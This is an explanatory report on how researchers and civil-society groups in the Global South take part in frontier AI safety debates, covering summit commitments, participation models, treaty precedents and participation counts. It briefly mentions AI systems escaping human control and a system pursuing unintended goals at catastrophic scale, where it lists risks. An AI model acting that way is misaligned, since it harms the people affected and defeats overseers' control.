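# How researchers and civil society in the Global South take part in debates on advanced AI safety

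## The Global South, frontier AI companies and who decides what they are asked

A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which people in almost every country use. Researchers, universities and civil-society organisations (rights groups, unions, charities, think tanks) in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia want to help decide which safety questions those companies have to answer.

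Researchers and civil society groups in the Global South are far removed from the main decisions about advanced AI. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) observes that a few private companies now decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. States keep formidable powers over firms, he adds, but most of those powers work best against companies on a state's own soil, and most of the world relies on foreign suppliers. Third World Network, a research and advocacy group in Malaysia, cites an analysis by the think tank RAND which found that US systems drew about 93% of visits to the major language-model sites in August 2025 and Chinese systems about 6%. Website visits leave out models that people download and run themselves, so the Chinese share of actual use is probably higher, but either way the two countries account for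 nearly all of it.

### Two names for a group of countries, and the case of China

The Global South means the countries of Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and most of Asia and the Pacific that economists usually class as developing. UN Trade and Development excludes Israel, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. The grouping does not follow the equator, since India and Mexico lie north of it. The term spread as a less hierarchical replacement for "Third World", and it carries a political claim about colonial history and who writes international rules.

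Many groups prefer "Global Majority" to "Global South" because most of the world's people live in these countries. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, apply the name to countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have a history of economic marginalisation and whose people have been cast as ethnic minorities. Both names group together very different countries. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, includes the Middle East in the Global Majority, which groups the United Arab Emirates, sponsor of the Falcon family of large models, with Laos.

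Sources disagree on whether China belongs to the Group of 77, the bloc through which developing countries bargain at the United Nations. The bloc was founded by 77 states in 1964 and now has 134 members. *Global South Spotlight* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, calls China a key partner of the bloc but not an official member. *G77+China Summit in Cuba and its Global Implications*, an analysis by the think tank TRENDS, reports that the bloc lists China as a member. Diplomats get round the disagreement by using the name "the Group of 77 and China", as Uruguay did when it spoke for the bloc at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026.

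China bases its claim to belong to the Global South more on politics than on income. Levin's *China Will Always Be a Developing Country* quotes the foreign minister, Wang Yi, calling China "naturally a member of the Global South" because of a shared struggle against colonialism. In 2025 China gave up the benefits of developing-country status in World Trade Organization negotiations, but its representative there insisted that it would always be a developing country. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) attributed the same position to President Xi Jinping in January 2026. Not everyone accepts China's claim, and India did not invite it to the first Voice of Global South Summit in 2023.

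The claim does not fit the facts well in AI. Okolo and Raji describe computing power, data and expertise as Western assets "with China as a notable exception", and they list Baidu with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies whose choices become everyone else's standards. China sits with the developing countries in Geneva but is also home to companies that have to answer the questions. A Kenyan research group that wants to know how a Chinese model handles Swahili probably has no more influence over the model's maker than over Google.

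The bloc's position also differs from what many researchers in its member countries want. The Group of 77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" in Geneva. It acknowledged safety, transparency and human oversight, but its four priorities were capacity-building, finance, a Dialogue that leads to practical projects, and better coordination among UN agencies. None of these involves putting questions to AI companies, so a rights group in Lagos worried about a chatbot's behaviour cannot assume that its government's delegation will raise the matter.

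### What counts as frontier, and what counts as safety

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The definition that matters most in practice comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made voluntarily at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to a newer definition in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Like the Seoul definition, it is based on capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, but it also covers leading specialised models, robots, and agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision).

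The Seoul promises apply only to frontier systems, and a system stops counting as frontier once more advanced ones are released. The promises may therefore not cover the models that poorer users depend on, such as an older, cheaper one that a rural clinic still uses.

"AI safety" is the more contested term. In its narrow sense, it means preventing catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and systems escaping human control. The broad sense covers any harm from AI, including discrimination, false information, surveillance and lost livelihoods. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad sense. They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They argue that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked,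 yet often treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. The definition matters because it affects who counts as an expert, which research is taken seriously and whom officials invite to speak.

There is a reasonable case for the narrow focus. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. The 2025 edition had covered all four. They wanted to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier, where uncertainty is high and careful analysis adds most, and to complement a new UN scientific panel with a wider remit. The report still covers fraud, labour markets and human autonomy, so its scope extends well beyond catastrophe. But this division of labour disadvantages people whose evidence concerns the topics the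 report dropped.

Okolo objects more sharply that the dominant idea of AI safety reflects Western institutions and favours abstract future scenarios over harms that marginalised communities already suffer. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote more mildly in a foreword to the 2026 assessment that for the Global South, safety goes together with inclusion and institutions able to act.

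This dispute is partly factual, because people disagree about how likely the catastrophes are. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want each effort judged by the harm it prevents, which would not necessarily favor work on present-day harms. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely enough could accept the broad definition and still spend most of the money on the narrow agenda. The broad and narrow meanings also overlap. If a model refused to explain in English how to culture a dangerous pathogen but complied in Amharic, the gap would be both a language problem and a catastrophic risk.

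### From a worry to a release decision

Suppose doctors in northern Nigeria notice that a chatbot gives sound advice on drug doses in English but dangerous advice in Hausa. Five things have to happen before their worry can affect what a company releases.

1. Someone documents the risk. The doctors save the questions and answers, note which version of the model produced them, repeat the exercise to rule out a fluke, and explain who could get hurt.
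2. Someone turns the record into a test or a disclosure demand. A test needs a fixed set of questions, a scoring rule and a mark that counts as failure. A disclosure demand is simpler: the company must state, for instance, in which languages it checked medical advice.
3. A company or a government adopts it. The company adds the test to its routine, or a government makes the disclosure a condition of doing business.
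4. The company or an outside tester publishes the results, so that others can check them.
5. The company decides whether to release the model, and the results may weigh in that decision. They carry most weight if someone has settled beforehand what a failure leads to, such as a delay or an extra safeguard.

Researchers' concern that AI could help novices make biological weapons has already led companies to build tests for this risk. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The companies added these safeguards even though nobody had shown that the models gave such help. Someone raising a complaint about Hausa drug doses today could expect to face a much heavier burden of proof.

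The Seoul commitments show how a summit can produce a demand for disclosure. Sixteen companies signed, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, and agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's own policy on severe risks. It sets out which dangers the company tests for, what level of danger it would find intolerable, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. Publication allowed outsiders to scrutinize the frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve of them on 65 criteria. But around December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Three of these are Chinese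 and one is Emirati, so a campaign aimed only at Silicon Valley would miss those four.

Control over the path is spread unevenly among five kinds of body.

- Companies, through their safety frameworks, choose the risks, the thresholds and the consequences, and they take the release decision.
- Outside evaluators design and run tests, usually on models and terms that the company has agreed to.
- AI safety institutes, which are government bodies, test models and advise their own governments; India opened one in January 2025, the first in the Global Majority by Okolo's count.
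- Summits of governments and companies produce public promises, which they have no means of enforcing.
- UN bodies gather evidence and give every state a place to talk, with no say over any release.

Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions are turning some of the practices at the third step into legal requirements, although most remain voluntary.

Under the Seoul text, companies should define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. A home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters, and the text does not similarly name the governments of countries that only use the model. Companies also promise to explain "how, if at all," they involve outsiders such as civil society, academics and the public in assessing risks, so a company could keep that promise by explaining that it involves no outsiders.

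Companies also revise their frameworks, sometimes quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. Five are numbered 3.0 or higher, and the first of those dates from February 2026. A group that gets its question into one version has to check that the next version still includes it.

Only the first of the five steps is open to anyone with an internet connection and patience, and even then there may be nowhere to report the findings. The World Internet Conference examined how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for, among other things, reporting incidents and near misses.

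### Four levels of participation

The best-known way to distinguish an invitation to comment from a say in the outcome comes from American town planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) studied federal programmes that were supposed to involve poor residents in rebuilding their neighbourhoods, and ranked their participation on eight rungs by how much power they had over the result. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win residents over or correct their attitudes. She calls the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because residents may hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Residents gain real power on the top three rungs. They can negotiate under partnership, hold most of the seats under delegated power, and run the programme under citizen control.

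One of Arnstein's examples shows why choosing the questions deserves a level of its own. Repeated surveys had found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but she writes that most of them had answered without knowing what else was on offer. They might have ranked playgrounds lower, she argues, if they had known that free health insurance was a possibility.

The evidence on frontier AI usually cannot separate all eight rungs of Arnstein's ladder, and the Seoul text gives outsiders nothing like the top two, so four levels are enough. The cases below are invented.

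| Level | Hypothetical case | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Being present | A Ghanaian researcher speaks on a summit panel. Officials finished the closing statement a week earlier. | A name in the programme |
| Being heard | A company invites comments on its safety framework. A Peruvian group points out that no test covers Quechua. The company replies politely and keeps its tests as they are. | A reply that deals with the point |
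| Setting the agenda | The Nigerian doctors persuade an outside evaluator to add drug-dose questions in Hausa to the tests it runs before release. | A new question in the test plan, traceable to the doctors |
| Changing a decision | The model fails the Hausa questions, and the company withholds its medical feature in Nigeria until a corrected version passes. | A record that ties the delay to the result |

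The fourth level departs from Arnstein's scheme because it concerns what happened, whereas she ranked the power people hold. The two do not always match. In Denver, planners had decided that residents who bought from overpriced local shops needed consumer education. Residents explained that the shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. This was only consultation, a token rung on Arnstein's ladder, but it changed the plan. Similarly, a well-documented fault report might lead to a change in a model even if its author never sat on a committee, while a group with a permanent seat might change nothing.

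Arnstein warned that participation in real life might have 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. The second warning applies to the Global South, where a well-funded institute in a capital city may reach the third level while the farmers it writes about have not reached the first. It is also hard to prove that anyone has reached the top level. A company that changes a model after criticism may have already planned the change, and often only the company has the records that would show whether it had.

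## Reasons for and against wider participation

Powerful governments and companies decide whether to let the Global South into their discussions of frontier AI, and researchers and civil-society groups there decide whether joining is worth their scarce time. In 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Adan weighed up the first decision in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written for GovAI, a British research organisation. She addressed officials in rich countries, who mostly discussed AI with each other in the G7, the OECD (a club of mainly wealthy economies) and the Global Partnership on AI.

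Adan favours inclusion but acknowledges three arguments for small forums. Small groups reach consensus more easily. The risks come mostly from the few countries with leading AI companies, so agreement among those countries could remove much of the danger. A small group's rules can also spread to everyone else later.

### How small forums have fared

Events since 2023 have weakened the argument that wider participation makes consensus harder. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 61 countries signed the declaration while the United States and Britain refused, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026). The same source counts 88 signatories in Delhi a year later, while Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* puts the total above 90, including the United States and China. The United States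 and Britain would have been members of almost any smaller forum, so excluding the Global South would not have secured their agreement in Paris.

Signatures are a poor measure of agreement, though, because a text that requires little is easy to sign. The Deccan Herald opinion article *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* calls Bletchley an exclusive affair, but still judges that it came closer than any later summit to concrete commitments with tangible requirements for companies. That supports the case for small forums. But Bletchley also had a narrower agenda, and different governments were in power in Washington and London, so its size may not be the reason.

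The case for leaving AI safety talks to a small group of countries, because they create most of the risk, has grown stronger. LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, counted 101 of the 109 most important machine-learning models as coming from the United States, Western Europe or China. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned about $320 billion of AI-related capital spending for 2025 alone, which according to Tech Policy Press' *AGI vs AAI* is more than the health budgets of all 55 African Union states combined. Few newcomers can match that. But an agreement among the countries that matter most would have to include China, which belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so the argument supports a different small forum from the ones rich countries already had.

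As examples of rules that spread, Adan cites the European Union's data-protection law, which other countries copied, and a minimum tax on companies that began in the OECD and G20 and grew to cover more than 130 countries. Henderson (1999), in *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment*, adds the older case of Mexico, which joined the world trade pact of 1947 some forty years after others had written it. The AI summits have also spread, from Britain to South Korea, France and India, but their subject changed from safety to action to "impact", as the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, points out. The later hosts kept the meeting but loosened its original agenda, which a small group hoping to export its rules would not want.

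### Diffusion, rivals, expertise and fairness

Adan's main practical reason for inclusion is that many countries will eventually be able to build what only a few can build today, as training gets cheaper and knowledge spreads. For some dangers, one country's carelessness is enough to put every country at risk. Her example is biological design tools, specialised AI models that help scientists design biological molecules and that could be misused to make weapons. These tools need comparatively little compute, so if a single government fails to stop the publication of a dangerous one, the whole world is exposed.

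Open-weight models have confirmed about half of this. Anyone can download models that are months behind the most advanced ones, and no government can recall the copies. Running a large model is harder, and training one is harder still. Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* reports that 95% of African AI practitioners work on ordinary laptops without graphics chips, or use such chips through free cloud services with awkward limits. Older capabilities therefore spread widely while the newest stay with a handful of companies. Adan's argument and the argument for small forums can both be right, about different models. A few countries could settle most of what happens at the frontier, but controlling what people do with last year's models requires nearly everyone to take part.

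Some Southern governments might also influence frontier AI. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome*, argue that a country gains influence over catastrophic risk if it hosts the computers that train advanced models, if its workers rate model answers during training, or if its developers adapt powerful open models. They add that developing countries have long shaped multilateral rules, such as those on climate and patents. India, their leading example, had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, four of them among the world's 500 fastest. That is still far from hosting a frontier training run, and a researcher in Malawi or Bolivia can't infer anything from it about their own government's influence.

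Weak rules in one country can also attract harmful activity from others. In *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, Podar, Baffour and colleagues, young advocates for the campaign group Encode, expect AI companies to exploit gaps between countries' laws. They compare this to the 1980s and 1990s, when rich countries shipped toxic waste to poorer ones with laxer laws until governments agreed the Basel Convention.

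Adan also warned that China would gain influence if Western governments excluded Global South countries, citing its Belt and Road infrastructure programme and an AI study group in BRICS, the bloc that Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa formed. Alignments since then seem more mixed than a contest between two camps. China bargains alongside the Group of 77, India promotes a "third way" between the American and Chinese models, and the most public split, in Paris, separated the United States and Britain from their usual partners. US officials may fear a rival coalition, but a government such as Kenya's can ask for more from each side when both seek its support.

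The argument from expertise is easier to support. Podar and colleagues cite M-PESA, Kenya's mobile-money service, which lifted 194,000 households, about 2% of the national total, out of poverty but also exposed customers to new kinds of fraud. Kenyan officials had to work out responses that regulators elsewhere could learn from. A state attorney at Rwanda's justice ministry gives another example in The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper. *Gukora*, the ordinary Kinyarwanda word for "to work", was also a euphemism for killing that came up in trials after the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi. Someone who did not know this would not think to test whether a model recognises the euphemism.

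The argument from fairness is the only one that events could not disprove. A system released in one country can spread misinformation or put people out of work in any other, so Adan thinks the people affected should have a say. A critic could accept this and still question how much say they should have and who should have it.

### Two failed treaties

The remaining argument is early buy-in: Adan argues that countries that help shape an agreement are more likely to stick to it, and she cites two failed treaties as evidence. She writes that both "seemingly faltered due to their exclusionary approach", which bred mistrust among the excluded countries. She is right to hedge with "seemingly", because those countries' governments did not bring down either treaty.

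The Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI) would have limited governments' freedom to restrict foreign investors. OECD members began negotiating it in 1995 and gave up in December 1998. Henderson, a former head of the OECD's economics department who supported the treaty's aims, gives the members' own disagreements as the main reason it failed. He says they tried to settle too much at once and then would not accept limits on their own policies. Jackson (1999) lists some of the disputes in *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment*, a briefing for the US Congress. Canada and France wanted broad exemptions for culture, European governments wanted to keep favouring one another, and an American law against dealing in property that Cuba had confiscated angered both Canada and the EU. In August 1997 a draft leaked onto the internet, and campaigners in several countries made the little-known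 negotiation unpopular with voters.

Exclusion played some part. Jackson notes that Canada and some EU members wanted to move the talks to the World Trade Organization (WTO) so that developing countries could participate fully. When France walked out in October 1998, its prime minister, Lionel Jospin, asked for a framework "including all the players, notably developing countries", according to European Sources Online. But eight non-members, including Argentina, Brazil and Chile, had attended as observers, and Henderson thinks their presence helped. A more inclusive process might also have produced no negotiation at all, an outcome that would have suited India, Egypt, Malaysia and Uganda, which resisted the idea of negotiating on investment at the WTO in 1996.

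The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) fits Adan's account better, up to a point. A group of mostly rich countries, plus Mexico and Morocco, wrote tougher rules against counterfeiting and piracy outside the WTO. The legal scholar Yu calls it a bad "country club" agreement. India and China attacked it at a WTO meeting in June 2010. They argued that it could upset a carefully negotiated balance and weaken provisions protecting the trade in generic medicines, according to the WTO summary reproduced in Geist's *WTO Report on TRIPS Council and ACTA* (2010). Cuba, Bolivia, Ecuador, Egypt, Peru and South Africa were also worried, according to Education International's *Developing countries denounce ACTA* (2010). Some ACTA participants replied that they had met elsewhere because other countries would not discuss enforcement properly at the WTO, and small forums do make some agreements easier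 to draft.

Europeans kept the EU out of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA). The European Parliament (2012) rejected it by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions, after street demonstrations and a petition with 2.8 million signatures from around the world. David Martin, the member responsible for the file, objected that the text was vague and could endanger citizens' liberties.

So the treaties are weak evidence that excluded governments cause agreements to fail. They are better evidence that a small group of governments cannot count on its own citizens' support, and that campaigners without a seat in the negotiations can help to defeat an agreement, even on shaky grounds. Neumayer (1999), in *Multilateral agreement on investment*, gives civil society an important role in the MAI's failure but thinks the critics misjudged what the treaty would have done. However, stopping an agreement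 is easier than getting a new measure adopted. A Kenyan group that wants an AI company to add a safety test needs the company to do something new, which a campaign that can only block things will not achieve.

### Governments and civil society

Most of Adan's essay concerns countries, and much of it does not apply to researchers or rights groups. The arguments about diffusion, buy-in and competing coalitions are reasons to invite ministers, because only a government can police what people publish on its territory, ratify an agreement or join a rival bloc. A summit could address all three concerns without inviting universities or charities. The argument about expertise does apply to non-government groups, and probably applies better to researchers than to diplomats. The argument about fairness also applies if one doubts that the government speaks for the people affected.

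Henderson, who watched campaigners help to defeat a treaty he favoured, argues against giving such groups a place in negotiations because they are neither elected nor accountable to an electorate. He would keep them informed and consult them, but leave negotiation to governments. His argument applies only where a country has "a democratically elected and responsible government", and with AI the government may itself be the danger. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) cites warnings about AI-powered surveillance of journalists, politicians and activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe. People under such surveillance would gain little from their governments having a seat at a safety summit.

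Henderson was also writing about treaties between states. When a private company alone decides what to test before a release, a rights group that questions the company does not take authority away from any parliament.

His doubt about whom these groups represent is harder to answer. In *New Global Governance Window*, Wiaterek argues for giving the Global South seats in AI governance, but concedes that inclusion may mean finding "the right mix" of people rather than including everyone. Abungu and colleagues observe that governments co-opt some civil-society organisations and that many others lack money. Inviting "civil society" can therefore bring in groups aligned with a government.

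### Is frontier AI worth the effort?

Podar and colleagues suggest three reasons why countries in the Global South have missed AI safety summits: they were not invited, they lacked the staff and resources to contribute, or the agenda left out their concerns. An invitation solves only the first problem. The other two raise the question of whether frontier AI is worth these countries' effort.

Abungu and colleagues describe six dangers of highly capable AI for the Global South, most of which arise because countries there have weaker defences against the same technology. They define highly capable AI as systems that match or outperform people at economically valuable tasks and pursue long-term goals with little supervision. In December 2024, they expected such systems within five to ten years. Both lead authors have worked with the Nairobi-based ILINA Program.

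- Countries that sell cheap labour could lose their customers, as foreign companies automate call centres and IT services and bring the work home.
- Wars could become deadlier. Armed groups would not need to build AI weapons, since foreign powers already supply drones to the warring sides in Sudan.
- Rulers could watch and censor people continuously, with machines that never refuse an order, in countries where courts and data-protection agencies are weak.
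- People could be easier to manipulate where trust in AI is high and schooling limited.
- Models trained mostly on Western text and Western judgements could push other cultures further to the margins.
- A system that pursues goals its makers did not intend could kill very large numbers of people, everywhere.

The evidence for these dangers varies in strength. The explanation of how jobs would be lost is specific, and countries can check their own exposure. The claim about manipulation rests largely on surveys of trust, literacy rates and research on who believes false information, none of which measures how people respond to a persuasive machine. On culture, Abungu and colleagues doubt that later training on local data can undo what a model has learned. That seems too pessimistic for open-weight models, whose behaviour outsiders often change in this way. The last danger is hardly specific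 to the Global South, though Abungu and colleagues add that deaths there would be especially unjust, because the technology comes from richer countries and mainly benefits them.

Abungu and colleagues argue that regulating AI at home is not enough, because users can get round a national block with a virtual private network, the data centres may be abroad, and regulators are short of money and expertise. They want Southern governments to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI and to form coalitions that press AI companies while the systems are still in development. They suggest that researchers and civil society could lobby their own governments or Western ones, or persuade Western counterparts to get their governments to ask the companies more questions. The last route resembles the campaign against the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which worked largely through politicians in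 rich countries. But the paper has eight pages on the dangers and only about two on what to do, and the fact that Southern countries are badly exposed to a risk does not show that they can reduce it.

A columnist in the Cape Argus (2025), a South African newspaper, takes the opposite view, writing "Forget AI." The columnist argues that poverty, unemployment, corruption and unreliable energy should come first, and that AI will drive development only once a country has a capable, democratic state. On energy, the Brookings article reports that only 51.5% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022.

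The Rwandan attorney in The New Times disagrees with both positions. The attorney thinks waiting until countries are "ready" is dangerous, because AI tools already influence decisions about loans, schooling and health care, but would address those decisions before the threat to humanity's future. For example, a credit system trained on Western norms might refuse a West African family a loan for a funeral because it treats the expense as irresponsible.

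How far these views conflict depends on whose time is being used. A ministry with one AI official has to choose between sending them to a frontier AI summit and having them work on the credit system, and the credit system is probably the better use of their week. A machine-learning researcher in Kampala who joins safety debates does not take labour away from work such as repairing power lines. Tombe (2026) argues in *Priorities for Africa* that global governance alone cannot protect African states and that national and regional responses need strengthening, which suggests doing both where there are enough people.

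The other disagreement is about how urgent wider participation is. Wiaterek uses the idea of a "policy window", a brief period when a problem, a solution and political will come together, and quotes a 2023 warning that the window for including Africa "may well be closing fast". She admits that she may be overconfident that such a window exists. Summit agendas have changed with every host since then, so for summits, at least, the window keeps reopening. Urgency is easier to justify for systems that companies are designing now, if Abungu and colleagues are right that domestic rules will come too late to change them.

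### Whether to turn up

In January 2026, a month before the Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute and two partners, Aapti Institute and The Maybe, asked civil-society groups, "Should we even engage?" The groups had several reasons not to. The summits were typically invitation-only, with a day of closed talks between governments and industry that almost no civil-society groups could attend. Voluntary promises could create an illusion of progress while companies carried on as before. Campaigners also had more power in national fights over regulation, or local ones over data centres, than at the summits.

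The usual argument for taking part is that if critics stay away, nobody contradicts what the companies say. The AI Now Institute made a similar argument, noting that the Bletchley summit's focus on future catastrophes had provoked a heated debate about existing harms. It hoped that the Delhi summit's language of impact and Global South leadership would offer a similar opening. Afterwards, the institute's *Reframing Impact Beyond Impact Lingo* (2026) proposed "reframing" the summit's vocabulary rather than adopting or rejecting it. In interviews for the series, twelve critics answered unsubstantiated claims with evidence and concrete alternatives.

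The experience of the MAI's supporters, who lost, backs this reply to some extent. Henderson complained that governments and businesses never answered the campaigners forcefully, so the opposition "made virtually all the running". Silence badly hurt the treaty's supporters, and it could hurt critics of AI companies just as much. But the campaigners won that argument in public, not inside the OECD. More than forty groups met the negotiators in October 1997 and apparently came away feeling ignored. Critics who decline an invitation can still speak out, and AI Now could have done its interviews without attending any summit.

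Besides the air fare, one reason against attending a summit is that critics who go without a comparable platform lend the event some of their credibility, whether or not anyone listens. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Impact Summit Promises Little More Than Spectacle* objected that Delhi's programme gave multinational companies equal standing with governments but gave labour leaders and rights defenders no comparable platform. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, credit the summit with a less Western-centred agenda but report criticism that it physically excluded civil society.

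The choice is easier for some groups than for others. A union that can already reach its own parliament and press loses little by skipping a summit. The hypothetical doctors in northern Nigeria described earlier, who have a file of dangerous drug advice in Hausa, have evidence that nobody else will present, so an hour with the right company engineer may justify their trip.

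## Who takes part today

By the end of 2026, few governments in the Global South were regularly taking part in international work on AI safety. Several dozen research institutes and campaign groups there took part, most of them small, and they have formed several networks since 2022. The figures for governments are more reliable than those for people, although each depends heavily on what its compilers decided to count.

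### Counting countries

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, gives a widely quoted count of how many of the 193 UN member states had joined any of seven selected AI initiatives from outside the UN. The seven were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, ministerial statements from the Global Partnership on AI and the G7, the Bletchley and Seoul summit texts, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Seven countries had joined all of them, 44 had joined only one or two, and 118 had joined none.

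| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

The seven countries that had joined every initiative are the members of the G7. No other country could have joined them all, because one was a statement by G7 ministers. Brookings' *The good, the not so good, and the ugly* argues that it makes sense for the G7 to have taken the lead, because AI has advanced most in those countries. This explains the seven reasonably well, although China is also advanced in AI and is not among them. It explains less well why 118 countries had joined none, since joining just one would have taken a country off that list, and 117 of the 118 are in Africa, Asia, the Pacific, Latin America or the Caribbean. However, the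 figure of 118 partly reflects whom the hosts invited, because governments signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts as summit guests.

The advisory body's count left out regional agreements, as well as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, all three of which had very broad support. The count also ends with the Seoul summit in May 2024. Adding the 88 Delhi signatories reported by Research ICT Africa would leave at most about 105 countries in none of the initiatives counted.

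The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites the UN figure and also reports that only six of 40 countries have signed all five key declarations on AI safety. The second figure comes from the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), a ranking by Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng also co-led the conference's report. The six countries are Britain, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Only Singapore could be counted as part of the Global South, and it is richer than most of the other five.

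One of the five items was a meeting, the first gathering of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, so countries could not have signed it. Two more items concern military AI. The other two are the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, which concern civilian AI. Twenty of the 40 countries endorsed both, including Chile, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Brazil endorsed only the Bletchley declaration and Mexico only the Seoul one. The Global South therefore looks much less absent if one counts only these two declarations.

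The choice of countries also distorts the result. South Africa is the only African country among the 40. Kenya is missing, although it joined the network of safety institutes and its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, believed in February 2026 that it was still the only member from the Global South. Denmark is included and took part in none of the ten activities that Zeng's group recorded, so a country's absence from them does not always mean that it was too poor to attend or was not invited. Argentina has no recorded activities either, yet it ranks 13th overall, two places above India, probably because the group counted its AI Unit for Security as a national safety institution. The reference for that unit is a government notice about fighting cybercrime.

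Signatures reveal little about what a government does at home. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The only match for that percentage among totals up to Africa's 54 countries is 11 out of 41, so the measurement presumably missed about 13 countries. The bar was also low, since a rule about the accuracy of an automated benefits system might count as activity without covering frontier AI. The paper adds that African countries have teams for responding to computer security incidents but that none has an AI safety institute or office, so Kenya joined a network of such institutes without having one.

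All three figures predate the Delhi summit, and none measures what researchers and campaigners do. Malaysia, for instance, took part in none of Zeng's ten activities, but a Malaysian research institute belongs to the largest Southern network on AI safety.

### Counting people

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI safety researchers or safety fellows by the country they work in. The closest substitute is a count of papers by Zeng's group, which searched DBLP, a computer-science bibliography, for AI safety papers up to February 2025 and sorted them by country. China had 9,521 and the United States 9,319, together more than half the total across 40 countries. India had 784, about 2%, and Brazil 277, less than 1%. South Africa was one of 20 countries that together had 1,456.

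The group searched for these papers using keywords chosen with help from the language model DeepSeek-R1. The topics range from alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what people intend, to data privacy and the security of industrial equipment. Many of the researchers who wrote them probably don't think of their work as AI safety. South Africa is the only African country included in the figures.

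*Whose fairness?* (2026) counts authors by country in a neighbouring field, research on bias in AI. The United States has 1,145, China 241 and Britain 183. India has 64, the most of any country in the regions that the paper classes as underrepresented. There is no sign that work on bias is more evenly spread between countries than work on safety. There are about 16 American papers on bias for each Indian one, against about 12 to one in Zeng's count of safety papers, though the two counts used different methods, so the gap between the ratios may mean nothing. These figures cast some doubt on the common hope that a broad definition of AI safety, which includes discrimination, would bring in many more Southern researchers than a narrow one about catastrophes.

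Any future count will also have to decide whether to classify people by where they are from or where they work. Segun and colleagues, 25 people in all, describe themselves as researchers and practitioners from Africa, but four of them list a university in Britain or Luxembourg as their workplace. A count by country of work would place those four in Europe. They include Adan and Abungu, who are among the most persistent advocates of giving the Global South a say in frontier AI. Wiaterek, another such advocate, is also one of the 25. So few people write about this subject that the same names recur.

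### Africa

The ILINA Program in Nairobi, where Abungu and Iradukunda have worked, is the African group most clearly concerned with catastrophic risk. AI Safety South Africa, in Cape Town, trains people who want to do research on similar risks.

The Global Center on AI Governance came to AI safety from work on human rights and inequality. Its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes a team of 13 in its second year of operation. Its largest project is the Global Index on Responsible AI, for which about 150 researchers around the world collected more than 100,000 pieces of evidence on how countries protect people's rights. It also ran a survey with South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council. The survey, based on 3,095 interviews, found that around two-thirds of South Africans have a very limited grasp of what "AI" means. This is a problem for consulting the public about frontier AI, because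 people cannot easily choose between risks they have never heard of.

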